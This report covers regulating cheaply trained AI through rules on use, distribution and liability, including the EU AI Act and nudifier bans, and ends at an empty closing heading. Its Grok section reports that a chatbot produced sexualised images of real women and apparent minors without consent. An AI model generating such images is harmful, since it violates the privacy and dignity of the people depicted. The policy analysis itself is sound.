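# Governing cheaply trained AI through rules on use, distribution and liability

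## Why would anyone regulate AI after it is built instead of while it is trained?

A government can regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) model while a developer is building it, or regulate what people do with it afterward. For the most powerful systems, much of the effort so far has gone into the building stage. Training such a system takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and the hardware required is expensive and hard to hide. Compute governance means controlling AI by tracking or restricting the chips and clusters that developers use for training.

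Regulating AI during training depends on training staying expensive. If somebody could train a powerful general system on a good desktop computer, inspectors would have nothing to look for. The law would then have to rely on deployment-side rules, which apply after a model is built and cover its release, hosting, sale and use, and the harm it does. As of late 2026, cheap training of the strongest systems is hypothetical, but governments have long experience with other things that people can make in private, such as home-made guns, malware and synthetic drugs.

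### From training to use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer chooses the network's design and collects data, which for a language model is mostly text from the internet. During training, the network predicts pieces of that data, and a procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with a smaller amount of training, called fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost.

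Training an AI model produces a file containing its trained parameters, or weights. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor its customers and cut them off. If it publishes the file instead, the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, copy and alter its parameters. Running a model to get answers is called inference, and a single answer needs very little compute compared with training.

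The law can regulate different people at each stage. During training, it can require the developer or the data centre's owner to report a project, seek permission or stay under a limit. Before release, it can require safety tests or forbid publication of the weights. After release, it can put duties on the websites and cloud companies that host the model, punish users for particular acts, and order someone to pay for damage.

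Waiting until after training leaves regulators with far more machines to worry about. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time, takes 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics chips (GPUs), while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication either, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

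### Compute as the favoured point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper names four related properties. Large training projects are detectable because they fill data centres and draw a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a seller or a government can keep chips from a buyer, and quantifiable because engineers can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model. Finally, a handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few.

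Training compute can be measured, so lawmakers could write thresholds for it into statutes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers above it must make certain public disclosures and report incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). A 2023 US executive order also required reporting above 10^26, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

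*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a US law journal, recommends using a training compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny while sparing universities and small firms. Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal or prove it dangerous. Before training begins, developers can estimate compute more reliably than anyone can predict the model's capabilities.

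Even advocates of compute governance never thought it would cover everything. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, and they concede that specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute. Compute thresholds also rely on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical means of checking those figures.

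### What falling costs do to a threshold

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price fell because a dollar bought about twice as much computing every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for the task every nine months. For AI more broadly, Barnett collects estimates of the gain from algorithms alone, which range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. That range is too wide to support a confident date for when a particular capability will become cheap.

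A compute threshold meant to identify the most capable models in 2023 can miss much stronger ones three years later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI systems, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, which is above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, which is below it. Yet Kimi scores 148 on Epoch AI's general capability index, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scores 147 but took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, more than eighty times Kimi's figure. The estimates for closed models are rough, and the EU also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data production, so Kimi's total under EU rules may be higher. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but every reduction brings more and smaller developers under supervision.

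In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that any given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance, which also benefits the biggest spenders.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on each model, a small firm spends $1 million, and training efficiency rises tenfold every two years. In this example, $1 million initially buys one unit of training power, and some dangerous capability appears at 100 units.

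| | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, $1 million | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
| Large laboratory, $100 million | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Price of the dangerous capability | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Difference in avoidable error | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The laboratory has the dangerous capability from the start, and the small firm gets it four years later (the access effect). By then the laboratory has reached 10,000 units without spending more, still a hundred times the small firm's level (the performance effect). Heim and Pilz call the four years between a critical period. During it, a government can learn from the laboratory what capabilities to expect, and defenders can use the stronger model to prepare, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. They doubt that such preparation works in every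 field, since in biotechnology the attacker may have a lasting advantage.

The table's last row belongs to a different argument. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask what a hundredfold advantage in compute is worth. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's prediction error, L, falls as training compute, C, rises:

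L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. The rest, the avoidable error, shrinks ever more slowly as compute grows, and a hundred times more compute only about halves it. If the small firm's avoidable error is 1 at the start, the laboratory's is 0.49, a difference of 0.51. Four years later, the figures are 0.49 and 0.24, a difference of 0.25. The laboratory's advantage in accuracy has halved even though it still has a hundred times the compute.

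Because real laboratories do not hold their budgets constant, Gundlach and colleagues model a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year against a rival who never spends more than $1,000. The leader pulls away at first, but both benefit from better chips and algorithms, and the leader's extra spending buys less and less, so the gap peaks and then closes. With the formula above, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a leading model; with an older estimate of the scaling law, it peaks after about ten.

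It is doubtful how much of this carries over to the real world. Prediction error on human text is a poor guide to who will win a contest, where a slight edge may decide the outcome. Newer methods also train models on tasks and data that the models generate themselves, so the leaders are no longer approaching the fixed ceiling that the formula assumes, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure of their model in such cases. They found that among models that cost about the same to run, the others quickly converged with the leaders, but the data on training budgets were inconclusive, and the gap there looked constant or even growing.

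The dispute over relative position matters less to a regulator than it seems, because both accounts have the small firm in the table reaching 100 units after four years. If 100 units are enough to do serious damage, someone else having 10,000 does little to reduce the danger unless they use them for defence.

### Ways around the count, and a possible break

Developers can also get more capability than the number of operations they run suggests. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from training that another company paid for. Ansari lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways to evade a threshold. Another way is to spread training over many small sites. Rahman concludes that regulators would need extra measures, such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection, to detect this.

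All these routes still begin with a great deal of compute somewhere, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that to change. He thinks large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for a system that could, say, found and run a billion-dollar company unaided, and that sooner or later someone will find a learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that such a system would need roughly one gaming GPU to match a human in ability and speed, and that this would be enough even to train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. He takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists, because the brain's design has to fit into a small genome and, without modification, lets people learn farming, science and rocketry.

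In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates how much computing power it would take to run artificial general intelligence (AGI). He takes the brain's own activity as an upper limit. He estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross its synapses every second and allows one arithmetic operation for each, which gives at most 10^14 operations per second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of 2023, performs about 8 × 10^13. He thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run the algorithm they carry out, like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC with such a card could run human-level AI some years after that AI is invented.

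He bases his estimate for training on human development. Raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of twenty takes about twenty times the brain activity of one year of that engineer's work, whereas an extrapolation from language models had put the ratio of training to use at several hundred million. Twenty years at 10^14 operations per second come to about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. However, one RTX 4090 would take about twenty-four years to perform them, so the claim about training on a single card depends heavily on the guess that the real requirement is far below the upper limit.

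Memory is also a weak point. Byrnes first held that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. In 2024, after a reader pointed to people with exceptional memories, he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, but he kept his headline odds. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, argued that training would need about a thousand GPUs because of memory. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the compute needed to run human-level AI was more than 3,000 times his estimate.

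No experiment supports the estimate that human-level AI could be trained this cheaply. It is an informed guess about an unknown algorithm, and the progress of the past two years has come from the large models that Byrnes discounts. The most natural objection is that if such cheap training were possible, some well-funded company would have done it already. Partly for that reason, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who used several methods to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, gave only 5% weight to the method that equates training with the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood. Byrnes fairly replies, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The possibility is worth planning for because, if the estimate is right, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system.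 Barnett, who wants governments to keep the power to halt AI development, grants that compute governance would probably be infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough.

### Where things stand in late 2026

For now, the strongest models come from a few laboratories with very large data centres, and open-weight models trail them by months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months overall, and at six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimates the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where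 they were not.

These figures lend the "Meek Models" thesis little support so far. The overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a steady lag is enough for the access effect. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the frontier models of a year or less before. The GPU's owner only had to download a model that somebody else had paid to train. So part of the problem that cheap training would create already exists, for any capability that an open-weight developer has reached. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leave out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

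When control of training fails or comes too late, lawmakers have four options left. They can forbid particular uses of AI, whatever model is used. They can impose duties on the channels through which models reach people, such as hosting sites, app stores and payment firms. They can control access to other things a wrongdoer needs, such as laboratory supplies, and protect likely targets. And they can make the people who build, spread or misuse a model liable for the harm it causes, which gives them a financial reason to be careful.

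## What do laws on the use of AI forbid, and would they reach a model trained at home?

A law that requires a bank to explain why its software turned down a loan applies whether the software was made by a large laboratory or by someone at home. Rules on use like this one would still work if training became much cheaper, because they apply even if nobody noticed the training. The EU's AI Act contains the best-known set of these rules, though it does not regulate most of what people do with AI in private.

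### The case for regulating uses

Much of the argument dates from 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, opposed it in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). In passages quoted by Willison (2024), Howard compared a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. He argued that if the law held them liable for that harm, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build general tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead, above all in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he recommended legislating for systems rather than models. A system is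 a working product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool.

The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in lightly regulated AI start-ups, makes the same case by comparing AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but lawmakers do not create a separate legal regime for making hammers. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI models to cars. A careful driver taking a big pickup truck through a city at 10 mph is less dangerous than an inexperienced teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. Likewise, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one that never leaves the laboratory. A model trained on the records of North American hospitals may misread those of a rural African clinic, and its training compute would not reveal this.

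A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that testing a model before release is also not enough, because no examiner can foresee what a system will do with a tool that does not yet exist. The commentary favours continuous checks on systems in use, much as the law supervises driving and medicine.

Two more arguments for rules on use apply directly to cheap training. Such rules don't require anyone to know where the copies of a model are. In the United States, they also raise fewer First Amendment problems than a ban on publishing a model. Courts have treated software code as a form of speech, so a ban would invite a constitutional challenge, whereas a law against fraud punishes conduct, whatever tool the fraudster used.

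### Acting after the capability exists

A use-based rule takes effect only once someone already has a dangerous capability. For unfair hiring software that is usually soon enough, because an authority can stop the practice and the employer can review the applications again. It is much too late if the capability is designing a pathogen and one person uses it once. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that the terms of open-source licences do not deter scammers or hostile states that already operate outside the law.

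Jérémie Harris, an AI safety advocate, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating AI one application at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). People might use a model like ChatGPT in healthcare today and in space exploration tomorrow, he said, and nobody can count all its possible applications. He applied this argument only to the more extreme risks, which he thinks come from the model itself.

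The analogies are also weaker than they look. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), who supported SB 1047, pointed out that cars, electrical appliances and buildings all have to meet safety rules. Speed limits bind every driver, but carmakers have duties too, so the comparison between the pickup and the Fiat supports having both kinds of rule. Frazier and Reddie nearly concede this, since they would keep compute thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses.

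Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than their supporters suggest. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the policy analyst Dean Ball agrees that they often end up far broader in scope than rules for a few frontier models. Any business might use AI and therefore have to comply. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating models or uses.

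These objections are sound as long as training stays expensive. But the alternatives that go with them, safety duties for developers and supervision of large companies, only work if the authorities can find the developer. Supervision of large companies would not cover a hobbyist with a few graphics cards, who would also have no compliance department to carry out safety duties. If training became cheap, use-based rules would still be a poor defence against catastrophic misuse, but they would be among the few rules that still applied to it.

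### How the AI Act is built

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current text.

The top tier is a list of prohibited practices. Nobody may, for example, score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated settings, build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, or use AI to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus added a ban on "nudification" apps and on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

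The next tier down covers high-risk uses, which are legal under conditions. Some involve safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The others are on a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, courts and elections. A listed system is exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task or otherwise has no material influence on a decision, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

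Most of these rules protect people from institutions with power over them, such as employers, lenders and the police. Neither list mentions writing malware or designing a weapon. The Act covers these dangers mainly in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and otherwise leaves them to criminal law.

A person's duties depend on their role. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and, for most listed uses, register the system in an EU database.

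Several exemptions matter for home-made AI:

- People who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" have no duties as deployers.
- The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions.
- Systems under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or are subject to the transparency rules, which cover chatbots and synthetic media.
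- Open-source general-purpose models have a partial exemption of their own.

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, except for the two new ones, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

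### A hobbyist in Lyon

A hobbyist in Lyon with four gaming cards could not today train a general-purpose model from scratch that comes near the frontier. She would more likely fine-tune a model she had downloaded. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this makes her the provider of a new general-purpose model only if she uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which few hobbyists will do.

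If she trained a model from scratch, she would first need to know whether it counts as general-purpose, which under the Act depends on whether it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough indicator, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 training operations and an ability to generate language, images or video. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission's draft had suggested 10^22. Byrnes's upper estimate for training a human-level system, about 6 × 10^22, falls between the two figures. Four RTX 4090s, at the speed given earlier, would need about ten years to reach 10^23.

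Her model would therefore fall below the indicator, but the European Commission accepts that such a model can still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. So the Act can cover a cheaply trained model because of its capabilities, provided that somebody examines them.

### Private use

If she keeps the model on her own computer and uses it for personal purposes, she has practically no obligations under the Act. She has put nothing on the market, and the personal-use exemption covers her as a deployer. She does not have to register the model, test it or tell anyone that it exists.

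Ordinary criminal law still applies. If she used the model to commit fraud for profit, she might also lose the AI Act's exemption for purely personal activity, but a prosecutor could charge her with fraud and would have little need for the Act. The police would probably learn of the model from a victim or by searching her computer during another investigation.

### Posting the weights

Uploading the weights to a public website makes her a provider only if she has placed the model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. A company that gives a model away to attract customers clearly meets this definition, but a hobbyist who earns nothing from her upload has a good argument that she doesn't, and so has no provider duties.

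If the upload does count as commercial, she is exempt from writing technical documentation provided she publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission adds that she must not monetise the model. She must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of her training data.

The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk". Training on her four cards would fall far short of the threshold of 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact. She would then have to assess risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, though the last duty makes little sense for a file that anyone can download.

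The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A provider whose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones must notify the Commission within two weeks, but a hobbyist would have to know about the rule and how her model compares. Otherwise the Office might learn of the model from a formal alert by a panel of scientific experts, a complaint from a business that built on it, or the news. Incident reports may not help much. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for models.

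Once the Office knows about the model, it can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the provider to withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though any fine has to be proportionate. These powers don't remove the copies that other people have made. If she posted the weights anonymously from outside the EU, the Office may not find out who she is.

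### Selling access

If she charges customers, her activity is clearly commercial. She is now the provider of a general-purpose model and must meet all the basic duties, including technical documentation for the authorities and information for businesses that build on her model. If she sells a chatbot, she must also make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. A seller based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

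The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so the Office would be responsible for both her model and her chatbot. It would also be more likely to find out about them, because a seller has to advertise and take payments, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

But she does not need permission to start selling. Unless the model counts as a systemic risk, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require her to test whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so she could meet all her basic duties and still sell a dangerous model.

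### An employer screens applicants

Suppose finally that an employer uses the model to sort job applications. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so it matters who counts as the provider. If the hobbyist had advertised her system for hiring, she would be the provider, even if she gave it away under an open-source licence. If she offered only a general chatbot and the employer turned it into a screening tool, the employer becomes the provider of the high-risk system as well as its deployer. The same applies to an employer that downloads the weights and builds its own tool. The hobbyist would normally have to give the new provider information about her chatbot, but the Act releases her if she has clearly specified that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system.

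As deployer, the employer must assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI on them. As provider, it needs evidence about the training data and a written agreement with the model's supplier on access and information. The Act exempts suppliers of free software components from such agreements, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. An employer that took the weights from an anonymous account has nobody to sign the agreement with and little chance of documenting the data, so it would have to choose another model to comply with the law.

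A national market surveillance authority would enforce these duties, since the employer did not develop the underlying model. The authority could ask the AI Office for information about that model, and might learn of the tool from the EU database, a rejected applicant or a whistleblower. The Act has the most force in cases like this, because the employer can be located and has money and a reputation to lose.

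The employer does not yet have these high-risk duties, which start in December 2027. A private employer that begins using its screening tool before then can remain exempt from them until somebody significantly changes its design. Until the duties apply, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

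## What happened when governments banned AI tools that undress people in photographs?

A nudification tool, or nudifier, is AI software that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude picture or a sexual video. Bans on these tools are the most direct test so far of rules that apply after a model exists. The underlying models are cheap, many are open-weight, and they run on a home computer. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites surveys that found overwhelming condemnation of making and sharing such images. Since 2024, governments and companies have acted against the people who publish the images and the businesses that supply the tools. They have closed some sites and driven models off others, but most of the largest services are still running.

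### How the tools are put together

An image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures to generate new ones, or to replace part of a picture with something that fits the rest. Some developers, including the makers of Stable Diffusion, publish their models' weights, and other people then fine-tune copies on pornography or on photographs of one particular person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants fine-tuned on photographs of one person. These variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of them depicted women.

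Commercial nudifiers offer such a model through a website. The customer needs only a portrait and an email address, and the first few pictures are often free, as Köver (2026) describes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. The industry is small, and Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated its revenue at up to $36 million a year.

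### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent a federal crime in the United States, whether the image is a photograph or AI-generated. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so this duty began in May 2026. The Act does not ban AI tools that undress people in photographs, or making such an image without publishing it.

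A week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The site said a "critical service provider" had ended its service. Nobody has confirmed a link with the bill. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and measured what happened next on three other forums.

To estimate what would have happened without the shock, for each forum they took sections devoted to other kinds of pornography and weighted them so that their combined activity closely followed that of the deepfake section from November 2024 to April 2025. They then compared the deepfake section with this weighted mixture until the end of September. If the law and the closure had deterred people, activity in the deepfake section should have fallen below that of the mixture.

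Posting mostly rose above the level the mixture predicted. The deepfake section of the forum the researchers call Website A received on average 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 111 more new contributors. On Website B, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, though these images don't necessarily show real people, and the sections for "fakes" and "celebrities" did not change significantly. A 4chan board for sexual requests gained about 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts that the researchers read from that board, 86% asked for a sexual fake of someone, often a girlfriend, co-worker or classmate.

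Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved to other sites instead of shrinking, but their numbers look more like growth than migration. MrDeepfakes had collected about 49,000 posts in its seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained several times that. The method also cannot easily separate the effect of the law from the rapid improvement of image generators in 2025, which would have filled the AI sections faster than the others anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that a new criminal law and the loss of a leading site did not stop the growth, but much weaker evidence that they caused more of it. The data end almost eight months before the platforms' removal duty began, so they cannot show whether that duty works.

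### Suits against websites and an advertiser

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudification sites. By mid-2025 his office reported that ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. One operator agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop. This is the clearest case of a measure that cut customers off from these services. But a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and a judgment binds only the operators who were sued.

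In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind a nudifier called CrushAI to keep the company's advertisements off Facebook and Instagram. A win would take away a source of customers but leave CrushAI online. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Meta also blocks searches for words like "nudify", but that researchers still found the problem rife on its platforms. In December 2026 advertisements for the platform behind one of the ten most-visited nudifiers were again running on Meta.

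### App stores and search engines

Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch centre against online abuse, found no apps in either store made specifically for creating nudes, and concluded that the companies had apparently succeeded in banning them. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported about a hundred apps in the two stores that could undress someone. The findings are compatible, because developers had marketed many of the hundred as general image editors or face-swapping apps. A store can easily refuse an app marketed as a nudifier, but to find the others it has to test what apps do.

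The websites remained easy to find. Offlimits needed only a Google search to find pages that list and promote nudifiers. An audit cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that searches for terms such as "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one nudifier within the first 20 results. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the three search companies to block such results.

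### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai, a website where people share image models, hosted most of the variants in the Oxford count. In spring 2025, as the Take It Down Act was about to become law, payment firms pressed the site over its sexual content. Civitai tightened its rules and in May banned all models of real people. Its card processor still stopped serving it, and the site switched to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency.

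No legislature had gotten so many of these models taken down so quickly. However, the ban could not affect copies that people had already downloaded. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models back online at Hugging Face, a general library of AI models. That is far fewer than the 35,000 in the Oxford count, but it does not measure how many people kept using the files privately.

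### Grok

The episode that drew the most public attention involved a large company. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce masses of sexualised pictures of women without their consent. Some appeared to show minors, according to the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*. In it, the law professor Guido Noto La Diega explains that the EU can order a platform like X to change such a feature or switch it off.

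X at first blamed users for their prompts. Under pressure from several governments, it limited the image tool to paying subscribers. Later in January, it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Grok was in one respect the easiest case on this list, because its developer runs the model on its own servers and can change what every user gets, which nobody can do for a model whose weights have been published.

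### British law

Britain has rules for almost everyone involved. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent is a crime, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create one of an adult, even if the creator never shows it to anyone. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom, which enforces that act, has sent formal demands for information to two of the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied.

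The government is now legislating against the tools themselves and making sure the rules cover AI chatbots, according to Digital Watch, a news service on internet policy. It also plans guidance requiring internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply, which would give it a way to act against operators abroad.

The only measured outcome here is a discouraging rise in posting, and its cause is unclear. Britain required platforms to complete their first risk assessments by 16 March 2025, and posting in Website A's deepfake section began to rise above the predicted level that month. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran their analysis from that date and found a slightly larger gap, of 763 posts a week. They cannot separate the effect of the British deadline from that of anticipation of the American law.

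### The EU ban

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an addition to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. According to the recitals to the amending regulation, a provider can break the rule by supplying either a system intended for making such material, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material.

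This second route extends the ban beyond nudifiers, and would cover a chatbot like Grok. It does not extend to misuse of open-weight models that requires significant technical modification. Köver explains that if someone deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model, the law treats the result as a new system for which that person is liable. Civil society groups had warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

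The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Most nudifiers are small. A site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, and 7% of the whole industry's estimated revenue is about $2.5 million. These fines therefore threaten X far more than they threaten a company whose only product is illegal. An order to close would matter more to such a company, if an authority could enforce it.

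The only outcome data so far cover the first day of the EU's ban. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. To avoid abusing anyone, the investigators tested ten sites with a lifelike AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. These results do not prove a breach, because the law protects only identifiable people, but the sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box users tick to confirm that they have consent.

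Operators had known the date since July, but a count on the first day shows that they did not leave voluntarily. The one site that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep nudifiers from spreading. Most of the enforcement falls to national authorities, some of which are very new. Ireland's AI Office, which is responsible for many of the largest technology companies, was five months old. It is too early to judge what the authorities can achieve.

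An earlier audit provides a baseline for judging the ban later. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were online at the time. Another 22 were listed on pages that put a link to a nudifier beside their biography or portrait, so any visitor could make the image. A rule that requires platforms to remove pictures would not address these pages.

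### Commercial services and private copies

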